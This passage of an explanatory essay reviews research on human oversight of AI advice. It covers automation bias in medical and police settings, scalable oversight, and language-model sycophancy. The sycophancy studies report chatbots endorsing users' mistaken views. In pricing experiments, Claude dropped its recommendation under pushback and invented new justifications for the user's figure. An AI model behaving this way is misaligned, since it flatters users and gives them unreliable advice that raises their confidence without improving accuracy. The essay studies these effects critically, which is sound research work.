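People who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted them lost only 0.36 points of confidence on average, while those who switched gained 0.24. If someone is 90 per cent sure of her answer and an independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees, she can reasonably keep her answer, but she should now be only about 69 per cent sure. If the adviser had agreed, her confidence would have risen to 97 per cent. She should therefore lose more confidence from disagreement than she gains from agreement, but these participants seem to have done the reverse.

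This is the experiment's best evidence of confirmation bias, but it is far from conclusive. Ratings from 1 to 7 are not probabilities, and the participants had three diagnoses to choose from. Some may have kept their answer because the AI's explanation seemed poor. The researchers had no medical training and did not treat any diagnosis as correct, so it is unknown whether participants were right to resist. They also did not preregister the study (publish their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance).

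Participants took an average of 6.0 seconds to make their final choice after disagreement and 2.7 seconds after agreement. Spending longer on a disagreement is sensible, but it means that a shared mistake gets less attention than a disagreement in which one side may well be right.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a clearer test, an experiment on advice from other people. In *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others' opinion strength*, Kappes and colleagues (2020) let participants change how much they had bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's judgement. Participants took account of the strength of the partner's opinion when the partner agreed with them, but not when the partner disagreed. This is hard to defend, because a confident objection should usually lower a person's confidence more than a hesitant one.

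### What discretion corrects and what it blocks

Selten and colleagues conclude from their police study that experts' resistance to advice that contradicts them can be both good and bad for human control. Officers who weigh a recommendation against their own knowledge can correct a faulty system, but they may also reject a recommendation from a fairer or more accurate system because it goes against their habits.

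Which effect is larger depends on who is right more often. If the pathologist and the AI from the table made errors independently, and she kept her own answer whenever they disagreed, she would stop 14 of the AI's errors but block 24 of its correct answers. If the AI were right only 60 per cent of the time, she would stop 28 errors and block 18 correct answers. A reviewer may not know how accurate her AI is, and so may not know whether keeping her own answers helps or harms patients.

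The police study doesn't show which description fits the officers, because the suspects were fictional and there was no right location. The officers had also never used the system, and Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. Caution about new software is reasonable, but preferring their own hunches would be harder to defend if the officers had seen the system find suspects for a year.

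Human oversight is weakest when the officers and the software share a prejudice. Suppose officers believe that most burglars come from one neighbourhood, so they patrol it more and make more arrests there. Software trained on those arrests will tend to send officers back to that neighbourhood, and they will see no reason to object. If the developers then correct the software for this, its recommendations will start to contradict the officers' beliefs, and the officers may reject them. In both cases, the officers' discretion would preserve the prejudice. Selten and colleagues conclude that police forces can't rely on individual officers to judge the quality of an AI system and need organisational safeguards as well.

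An organisation's rules also affect how much discretion officers use. Selten and colleagues cite research on similar crime prediction systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch officers treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from their system's recommendations. The Dutch arrangement would be better for a force with a poor system, but a force with a good one might prefer the German arrangement, at least until the system started making mistakes.

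### An experiment to separate bias from sound inference

A better experiment would compare reviewers' reactions to the advice with how useful it was. It would need questions with known answers, a record of each reviewer's first judgement, and AI systems whose errors overlap with the reviewer's to different degrees.

Researchers could show pathologists archived images in which someone has already counted the cells, and ask whether tumour cells make up at least 25 per cent of each sample. Each pathologist would first answer unaided and state how likely she was to be right. She would then see advice from one of two real programs, both right 80 per cent of the time. One program's errors would be independent of hers, while the other would tend to make errors on the same cases as her. Before the main test, she would see how each program had performed on a set of practice cases, including how often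 it had been wrong when it agreed with her. Researchers would pay her more for more accurate probabilities, so she would have no reason to exaggerate.

A pathologist who is 70 per cent sure has odds of 7 to 3. If a program is right four times for every time it is wrong, and its errors are independent of hers, its agreement should multiply her odds by four, to 28 to 3 (90 per cent), and its disagreement should divide them by four, to 7 to 12 (37 per cent). For the program in the table that shares her errors, agreement should multiply her odds by a little less than two, and disagreement should divide them by seven. As a program shares more of her errors, its agreement should raise her confidence less and its disagreement should lower it more.

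A pathologist with confirmation bias would respond too strongly when a program agreed with her and too weakly when it disagreed. With automation bias, she would respond too strongly in both cases, and with algorithm aversion, too weakly in both. If she trusted agreement from both programs equally, she would be neglecting the overlap in errors. That would be a failure to learn from the practice cases, and it might be easier to correct than a preference for her own opinion. The researchers would have to analyse every case, whether or not the final answer was right, to avoid the selection problem in the pathology study.

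Pathologists should look at some of the images, chosen at random, a second time without any advice. This would show how often they correct their own mistakes when nothing reassures them. Suppose they corrected 20 per cent of their wrong first answers without advice, but only 5 per cent when the AI had made the same mistake. The AI would then have prevented three out of every four corrections. The share of corrections prevented is the number a hospital most needs to know, but it cannot be calculated from Rosenbacke's figures or the pathology study.

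The researchers should also record whether the pathologist zooms in on the tissue again, because someone can state sensible probabilities and still stop looking for evidence. In *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses*, Mendel and colleagues (2011) studied this kind of search without AI. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, 13 per cent of the psychiatrists searched for information in a way that favoured their preliminary diagnosis, and this made a wrong final diagnosis more likely. If pathologists looked again as often when the software agreed with them as when it disagreed, they would still have a chance of catching a mistake they shared with it.

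## Do chatbots lean towards what the user already thinks?

The software in the pathology study worked from the slide alone, so the pathologist's opinion could not affect its figure. A chatbot built on a large language model works from whatever the user types, which often includes the user's opinion. A benefits officer might write that a claimant's payslips look wrong to him and ask whether the chatbot finds signs of fraud. The reply may then depend on his suspicion as well as on the payslips.

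Agreement from a chatbot that leans towards the user's view is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In the earlier example, the reviewer was right 70 per cent of the time and the AI system 80 per cent, and an answer they shared was about 90 per cent likely to be right if their errors were independent. If the system is instead a chatbot that receives the reviewer's answer first and adopts it in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, they agree in 81 cases out of 100. They are right in 63 of those 81 cases, or about 78 per cent, which is slightly worse than the 80 per cent the chatbot would have achieved alone.

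### How often models agree with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate. It can result from training on human approval, in which companies ask people to rate a model's replies and then adjust the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement.

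People seem to rate agreement highly. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants rated replies that endorsed their actions about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than replies that disapproved. Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes of chatbots' agreement. A model may treat a user's guess as a request to confirm it, or may continue the conversation to fit what the user has written. They leave open how much each cause contributes.

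Some tests use questions with right answers. Batista and Griffiths cite one by Wang and colleagues, in which users stated a wrong answer as their belief. Models from seven families agreed with it 64 per cent of the time on average, and the figure for individual families ranged from 47 to 95 per cent.

Questions about personal life usually have no official answer, so Cheng and colleagues compared models with people. They gave 11 models more than 11,000 questions and statements about things users had done or were considering. The models endorsed the user's action 49 per cent more often than people did. One user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable", The Decoder reports.

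About 2,000 of the items came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. This choice set the human figure at zero, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the community would look sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion held when they used paid raters as the benchmark instead.

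Another way to measure sycophancy is to ask a model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this with 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In one opening message the user was leaning towards sending a substantial amount, and in the other towards sending little or nothing. The researchers sent all 60 messages to 54 models from eight companies and used another model to count the arguments for and against the user's leaning. All 54 models gave more arguments for it than against it. The facts were the same in both messages, so the user's stated leaning must explain the difference.

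The researchers found no significant increase in sycophancy since 2024. The model used to count arguments detected none in about a quarter of the replies, and the researchers scored those replies as evenly balanced. This probably makes the tested models look more alike than they are. The paper dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

### When the user pushes back

A count of first replies doesn't show what happens when the user objects. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested this on a business decision in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. They asked two of the smaller commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to act as a pricing strategist and recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The shirt cost $12 to make, and competing premium shirts sold for $40 to $95. Without any hint, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58.

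In some runs the researchers added a sentence to the brief saying, for example, that an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey had suggested a certain price. Both models moved towards the suggestion. Weight on advice, a measure normally applied to people, can be applied to the models here. Judging by the average prices, Claude moved about 0.45 of the way towards a suggestion of $78 but only 0.15 of the way towards $100. GPT moved 0.88 of the way towards $70 and 0.54 of the way towards $90. Some movement is reasonable, because a consulting firm's figure is evidence about the right price. Both models also gave less weight to less plausible figures.

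In other runs, the model first gave its own price. The researchers then asked whether it was sure and told it what somebody else had suggested. Claude switched to exactly the suggested price in over 97 per cent of conversations when that price was $52, $65 or $78, and in 64 per cent when it was $100. GPT switched to $70 in 32 per cent of conversations and to $90 in fewer than 1 per cent. GPT was therefore less likely than Claude to change a price it had already given, although suggestions made before it gave a price had influenced it more than they influenced Claude.

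Claude also changed its reasons. In one conversation it recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt. After a challenge that cited an intern's figure of $160, it recommended $160 and explained that the fabric and certification put the shirt in the luxury tier, although the brief had placed it in the premium tier. A manager who already wanted to charge $160 could leave this conversation with what looks like an expert's case for that price. After up to five challenges, Claude had accepted $160 in 83 per cent of conversations. It accepted $10, which is below the cost of making the shirt, in 13 per cent, and $1,000 in none.

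Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe this as the effect of asking "Are you sure?" But each challenge also contained a price and a source, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the question. The suggestions came from third parties rather than the user, so they differ slightly from an opinion the model is trying to match. And since the brief supported a range of prices, we can't tell whether $78 was a worse answer than $65. Still, the result suggests that people who argue with a chatbot while using it for a second opinion may get back a number they supplied themselves.

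### Why an unbiased person can still go wrong

An agreeable adviser is an obvious risk for someone with confirmation bias. Batista and Griffiths argue that it can mislead someone without any. They consider a Bayesian reasoner, who changes her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She has seen some data, d₀, and tells the chatbot which hypothesis she currently favours. It replies with a new example, d₁, and she updates her belief in each hypothesis h:

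p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Her new belief in h is proportional to her old belief multiplied by the probability of the example if h were true. Updating this way brings her closer to the truth as she sees more examples from the world. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples from her own hypothesis, so they fit it whether or not it is true.

Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers and thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers that go up in twos" and "any even numbers". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the narrow rule allows 10 sets, the broad rule allows 100, including those 10, and every allowed set is equally likely. Each set that fits both rules then has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so it is ten times as likely under the narrow rule.

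She tells the chatbot that she favours the narrow rule, and it offers 8-10-12. Her odds on that rule rise from even to 10 to 1, which makes her 91 per cent sure. It then offers 14-16-18, and her odds rise to 100 to 1, or 99 per cent. If the true rule is the broad one, she is now nearly certain of something false, even though her arithmetic is correct. If the chatbot had drawn its sets at random from the broad rule, the first would have had a 90 per cent chance of refuting her guess.

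She is mistaken about where the examples come from. If she knew that the chatbot would choose examples to fit her guess whichever rule was true, she would treat them as equally likely under both rules, and her odds would stay even.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, across many such people, the average belief does not move:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The E stands for the average over everyone's hypotheses and the examples they receive. In the number game, even odds mean that half the people name the narrow rule and half name the broad one. Everyone who named the narrow rule becomes 91 per cent sure of it. Of those who named the broad rule, one in ten receives a set that also fits the narrow rule and becomes 91 per cent sure of the narrow rule. The other nine in ten receive a set that rules out the narrow rule, so their belief in it drops to zero. The average belief in the narrow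 rule is therefore half of 91 plus a twentieth of 91, which is 50 per cent. This is where it began, so the group as a whole is no closer to the truth, although everyone in it has become more certain.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* reports a similar conclusion from a separate proof by a team led by Kartik Chandra at MIT: a chatbot's agreement can lead even a perfectly rational person into delusion. Such proofs establish that this can happen, but how often it does depends on whether real chatbots draw their examples from the user's guess and whether real users fail to allow for it.

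### The number game with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people recruited online. In their version of Wason's number game, GPT-5.1 supplied the sets of numbers and the hidden rule was "all three numbers must be even". Everyone began with 2-4-6 and played three rounds. In each round they stated their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions.

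| Sets the chatbot supplied | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about which sets to choose (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random sets, but grew more confident over the game. In another group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

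Uneven dropout weakens the comparison with random sets. About 16 per cent of people who saw random sets left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with about 2 per cent of those whose sets fitted their guess. If mainly confused people left, the random group looks more successful than it was. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because even if a fifth of that group had dropped out and all of them would have failed, about 24 per cent would still have found the rule.

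Sets chosen to contradict people's guesses did not clearly help them more than sets chosen to fit, which is a more serious difficulty for the theory. The researchers had predicted a benefit, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). One possible reason is that a set can contradict one guess and still fit a similar one. The researchers' own example, 2-8-14, refutes "goes up in twos" but still goes up in equal steps, so a player might swap one narrow rule for another. Random even numbers would often rule out several guesses at once. Confidence fell by 21 points among people given contradicting sets and rose by nearly 10 among those given sets that fitted. The evidence that agreement inflates confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it keeps people from finding the truth.

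Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. For discovery, however, they counted any difference of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is more than either group's success rate. It is safer to conclude only that the experiment found no difference between the two.

The default chatbot was worse than a source of random examples. But every player in the experiment used a chatbot, and none could test sets of their own, so the experiment cannot show whether the default chatbot was worse than no adviser.

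### Choices that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann included that missing comparison. They recruited about 1,500 Americans, who each worked through ten of the 30 decisions, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and rating support for a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. For each decision, people first indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or discussed the decision with a chatbot (GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o) for about three minutes. The user's first message to the chatbot normally included their leaning.

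As the counts of first replies would suggest, about 62 per cent of the arguments the chatbot raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. The researchers then measured polarisation, the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap was about 1.03 standard deviations (a common measure of how much people's choices vary) without a chat and about 0.81 after one. Chatting therefore brought the two groups' choices closer together, even though the chatbot mostly argued for people's existing leanings.

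Few experts expected this result. The researchers described the experiment to 249 academics, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

For some decisions, the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77 per cent, and the effect on choices almost disappeared. The gap between people's choices was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, which is indistinguishable from no change. More sycophancy therefore cancelled nearly all of the movement that the ordinary chatbot had caused, but it did not leave people's choices further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

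Being closer together is not necessarily better, and many of these decisions have no right answer. Where there was one, people who had used the ordinary chatbot made errors about 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had not, and they were also more certain. With the more sycophantic version, errors shrank by less and certainty rose by more, although the difference in errors was not always significant. Batista and Griffiths would expect that pattern, but here the result was a smaller improvement rather than harm.

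The figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, in which people who start at one end can move only towards the other. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's certainty about them, the overall effect fell to 0.13. People had also met each puzzle only a minute or two earlier and had little reason to defend a view of it, unlike a benefits officer who has suspected a claimant for months. Conlon and Schwardmann think sycophancy could do more harm where someone's identity or self-image is at stake.

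### Quarrels and politics

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people read a reply about somebody else's dispute and imagined that the dispute was their own. The differences in how far people felt in the right were larger there, at roughly two points in one experiment and one and a half in the other. Neither the reply's tone, warm or neutral, nor whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI system detectably changed these effects.

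These figures compare approving replies with disapproving ones. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from disapproving replies that made people doubt themselves. Disapproving replies could have produced the same figures by talking people out of justified grievances, though in the imagined disputes the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong.

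Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made views on four political topics more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The work had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost described it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in these experiments did not change attitudes, and only chatbots instructed to be more agreeable or more contrary sometimes did. If so, the experiments show what a more sycophantic product could do to political opinion but are weaker evidence about the products people already use.

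The studies compared different kinds of chatbot, which may explain why their findings on whether people want sycophancy seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an approving chatbot more than one that told them they had behaved badly, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already flattered people, with a more sycophantic version. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. These findings can both be true if people prefer agreement to criticism but don't want more agreement than they get now.

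The findings agree more on what persuades users. Rathje and colleagues traced the effect on attitudes to a one-sided selection of facts, and found that validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Cheng and colleagues detected no added effect from a warm tone. If a company made its chatbot less gushing but didn't change which arguments it presented, the chatbot would probably persuade users about as much as before.

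### Why the findings can all be true

The experiments on people differ in what they compared and what they measured.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Find a hidden rule | Default chatbot and random examples | Fewer people found the rule, and confidence rose |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 mostly economic decisions | Ordinary chatbot and no chatbot | Choices moved closer together, and errors shrank |
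| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Approving and disapproving replies | People felt more in the right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political opinions | Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots | Views became more extreme and more certain |

Conlon and Schwardmann found evidence that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none, while Batista and Griffiths found evidence that it can be worse than an impartial one. These results would conflict only if the same people had done worse on the same task with the chatbot than alone.

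The outcomes also differ. Confidence rose in both experiments, but in the number game it rose among people who were mostly wrong, while in the economic decisions with a right answer it rose along with accuracy. Neither the participants nor someone who measured only confidence could have told these situations apart.

The amount of new information probably matters most. Suppose the benefits officer has three reasons to refuse a claim, and a chatbot offers him five points, three for refusal and two against. Most of the points support his view, but if he had already thought of those three, only the two against are new to him, and he may well move towards paying. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest a similar explanation, that people who lean one way are more likely to have overlooked the arguments for the other. When 77 per cent of the arguments were supportive, people saw fewer of the ones they had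 overlooked.

In the number game, a set such as 8-10-12 contains nothing that could correct a player who thinks the numbers must go up in twos. Likewise, the officer would learn nothing that could correct him if the chatbot only restated his own three reasons in better prose. If he counted the restated reasons as new evidence, he would become more certain for no good reason. This explanation fits all four studies, but it remains a guess because none of them measured which arguments people already had in mind.

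### What would settle it for professional work

These experiments asked members of the public to make decisions about puzzles, quarrels and politics. Benefits officers could be affected more or less than those participants were. They know more, so a chatbot can tell them less that is new, but they may also be quicker to notice that it has left out a payslip. Their first judgements may be firmer, and they may word their questions in a way that suggests the answer they expect.

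To test this, researchers could give officers old claims for which later investigation has established the right decision. Each officer would first decide each claim alone and state how sure he was. He would then review a random third of the claims alone, another third with a chatbot that had received only the file, and the rest with a chatbot that had received both the file and his decision. After each review, he would decide the claim again.

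Suppose the officers' first decisions were wrong in 100 claims under each arrangement. On a second look, they correct 15 of these errors alone, 45 with the chatbot that saw only the file, and 30 with the chatbot that also received their decision. The chatbot would then be useful even when it received their decision, but sharing the decision would lead to 15 fewer corrections. If the officers corrected only 10 errors after sharing their decision, they would do better without the chatbot. The researchers would also need to count the right decisions that officers overturned under each arrangement, because a chatbot that made officers change their minds at random would also lead them to correct some errors.

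The officers should be free to argue with the chatbot, as they would at work. The pricing experiment suggests that the chatbot's first reply may be much more independent than its last, so a test that stopped after one reply could make it look safer than it is. Researchers would need to keep the first and last replies and check which one the officer followed.

An agency could run a cheaper check before involving any officers. It could submit each old file twice, once with a note that the officer suspects fraud and once with a note that he believes the claimant, and count how often the recommendation changes. It would have to repeat the check whenever the supplier updated the model.

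## Do reviewers notice and correct wrong recommendations?

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 of them wrong. Two reviewers check its answers, and each overrides 50.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 5 | 45 |
| Errors left | 60 | 140 |

Both reviewers override 5 per cent of the system's answers, so the override rate alone doesn't show which of them controls the outcome. The second does no better than someone who overrides 50 answers at random, since one answer in ten is wrong and a random 50 would include about five errors. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. To judge a reviewer, her employer needs to know the share of the system's errors she corrects (45 per cent for the first reviewer, 5 per cent for the second) and the share of its right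 answers she wrongly overrides (about 0.6 per cent for the first, 5 per cent for the second).

How many errors the reviewer can correct also depends on her own first judgement. If she had already made 30 of the system's 100 errors herself, she can notice at most the other 70 by comparing its answers with hers. If she had made 70 of them, she can notice only 30 that way. Suppose she also disagrees with 90 of the system's 900 right answers, and that when she disagrees she overrides 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones. With 30 shared errors, she corrects 42 errors and introduces 9, leaving 67. With 70 shared errors, she corrects 18 and introduces 9, leaving 91, although she has been just as careful.

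When the reviewer and the system share errors, their disagreement is also a weaker sign that the system is wrong. In the first case she disagrees with the system 160 times, and it is wrong in 70 of those (44 per cent). In the second she disagrees 120 times, and it is wrong in 30 (25 per cent). If she finds that the system is usually right when they disagree, she may reasonably start deferring to it, and she will then miss those 30 errors too.

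### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested grades that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

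| Radiologists | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital with accurate software could not easily tell from ordinary results which radiologists would catch an error.

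The drop from the first column to the second exaggerates the harm. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column, and some radiologists would have misread the mammograms with wrong suggestions even without AI. Dratsch and colleagues did not have anyone read the mammograms without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so nobody knows how many correct judgements the wrong suggestions overturned.

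A smaller experiment on brain scans did include that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 scans, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 in both conditions. This suggests that experience can protect people completely, but with so few readers, the result may reflect those individuals more than their experience.

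Readers can fail to correct an error because they defer to the software or because they never see the problem. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the trade site AuntMinnie, describes another mammography study, in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time. Many of them probably did not look long enough to suspect cancer, rather than suspecting it and deferring to the AI.

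### Errors that outlast the software

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied how working with a faulty system affects people's own judgement afterwards. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and decided whether each showed an invented disease. An image was positive if most of its cells were dark, though the colours were reversed for half the participants. Some participants also saw a label from a mock AI, which was right on 50 of the 60 images. In all ten errors, it labelled an image with 40 per cent dark cells as positive.

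The task was easy. In the second of three experiments, with 199 people recruited online, those who worked alone misclassified 6 per cent of the kind of images that the AI mislabelled. Those who saw the AI's labels misclassified 35 per cent, and they made more errors in the second half of the task than in the first. After the labels were removed, this group still misclassified 18 per cent of such images, compared with 5 per cent for those who had always worked alone.

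The researchers also added five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The instructions gave no right answer for these, and the AI had never labeled them. People who had used the AI classified 2.9 of the five, on average, in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. The AI users may have learned a slightly different rule from its labels. Vicente and Matute also consider a simpler explanation, that people needed time to start paying full attention again, but this does not readily explain why they classified ambiguous images in the direction of the AI's errors.

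In a third experiment, working alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors. Participants who began alone misclassified 7 per cent of the critical images, then 37 per cent once they saw the AI's labels. About 81 per cent of participants in this experiment said they had detected mistakes in the AI's advice, yet many still relied on it. Knowing that the system sometimes fails is not enough to correct an error, because a person also has to know that the specific answer is wrong.

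The participants were laypeople working on an invented disease, with nothing at stake. If professionals are affected in the same way, a reviewer who at first would make 30 of the system's 100 errors herself might make more of them after a year, and fewer disagreements would then alert her to the system's mistakes. An employer that tracked only the override rate would see it fall and might conclude that the software had improved.

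### Doctors with faulty advice from a chatbot

A language model can give a doctor reasons as well as an answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial, *Trust or Verify?*, to test whether doctors trained in AI would recognise bad reasons. The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted the chatbot.

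The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received error-free recommendations with physicians who received flawed ones. Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free recommendations and 73.3 per cent with flawed ones. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free recommendations and in 76.1 per cent with flawed ones.

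The second figure is an average over three patients with good advice and three with bad. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the patients with good advice, they must have reached the right diagnosis about 62 per cent of the time on the rest (the average of 90.5 and 61.7 is 76.1). So bad advice lowered their accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points on those patients. Some of the physicians had not consulted the chatbot, and the trial doesn't show how many read the bad advice and rejected it. It also had no group working without a chatbot, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better alone. The researchers planted the errors, so a newer model would not necessarily have changed the result.

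People may also be unable to tell afterwards whether advice helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they used AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that they had changed their answers, but apparently not whether the new answers were better. An employer would therefore learn little by asking staff whether the software had misled them.

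### Endoscopists who used the software well

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, found much better results among 21 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The endoscopists watched short videos of 504 growths and decided whether each was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. They judged every video unaided, then judged it again at least two weeks later with a real AI system's diagnosis on the screen. Laboratory examination of the tissue had already established the right answers.

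Correct advice from the AI multiplied the endoscopists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85. An endoscopist who would have been right 70 per cent of the time unaided would therefore be right about 89 per cent of the time with correct advice and 56 per cent with wrong advice. The endoscopists gained more from the AI's right answers than they lost from its wrong ones, and together with the AI they outperformed both the AI alone and themselves unaided.

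Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to how the endoscopists combined the AI's diagnoses with their own. The researchers asked the doctors how sure they were of their own diagnosis and how sure the AI seemed, and found that the doctors gave more weight to whichever seemed more reliable in that case. The display may have helped, because the AI's diagnosis could change from one frame of the video to the next, and a doctor might see it change on a difficult growth. The mock system in the mammography experiment gave a single grade.

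Everyone judged the videos without the AI first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But practice could not easily explain why the doctors did worse where the AI was wrong, and they received no feedback between sessions.

### Checking answers from a more capable system

The endoscopists could judge the growth well themselves, but a person who checks a system that knows more than she does has to look for evidence elsewhere. Research on how people can do this reliably is called scalable oversight. In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimate.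 They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

Half of the participants also received questions that the model had written to guide their research. This group got 73 per cent right and the other group 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each person spent about 16 hours on research, but neither group beat the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting every answer from the model.

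Participants' own research made them more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias towards the model's answer rather than the person's own first judgement. Many participants wrote that they had become surer of the model's answer because they had found nothing to contradict it.

A search that finds no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer is 75 per cent sure of the model's answer. Her search would turn up a contradiction 40 per cent of the time if the answer were wrong, and never if it were right. If she finds nothing, she should become 83 per cent sure. If her search would expose a wrong answer only 10 per cent of the time, she should become only 77 per cent sure. The participants had reason to doubt their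 searches, since they were not lawyers or surgeons. Experts who reviewed the model's guiding questions for the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39 per cent of the questions were likely to help a non-expert find the truth.

If people reason soundly, their average confidence in the wrong answers should also fall, because some searches will reveal the error. With the better search in this example, it would fall from 75 per cent to 50. The participants' confidence rose, so something misled them, but it may not have been confirmation bias. The wrong answers came from only 12 questions, and the websites that a non-expert finds on a hard surgical question may support the model's plausible mistake. To separate these explanations, Recchia and colleagues would have needed a group that researched the questions without seeing the model's answers.

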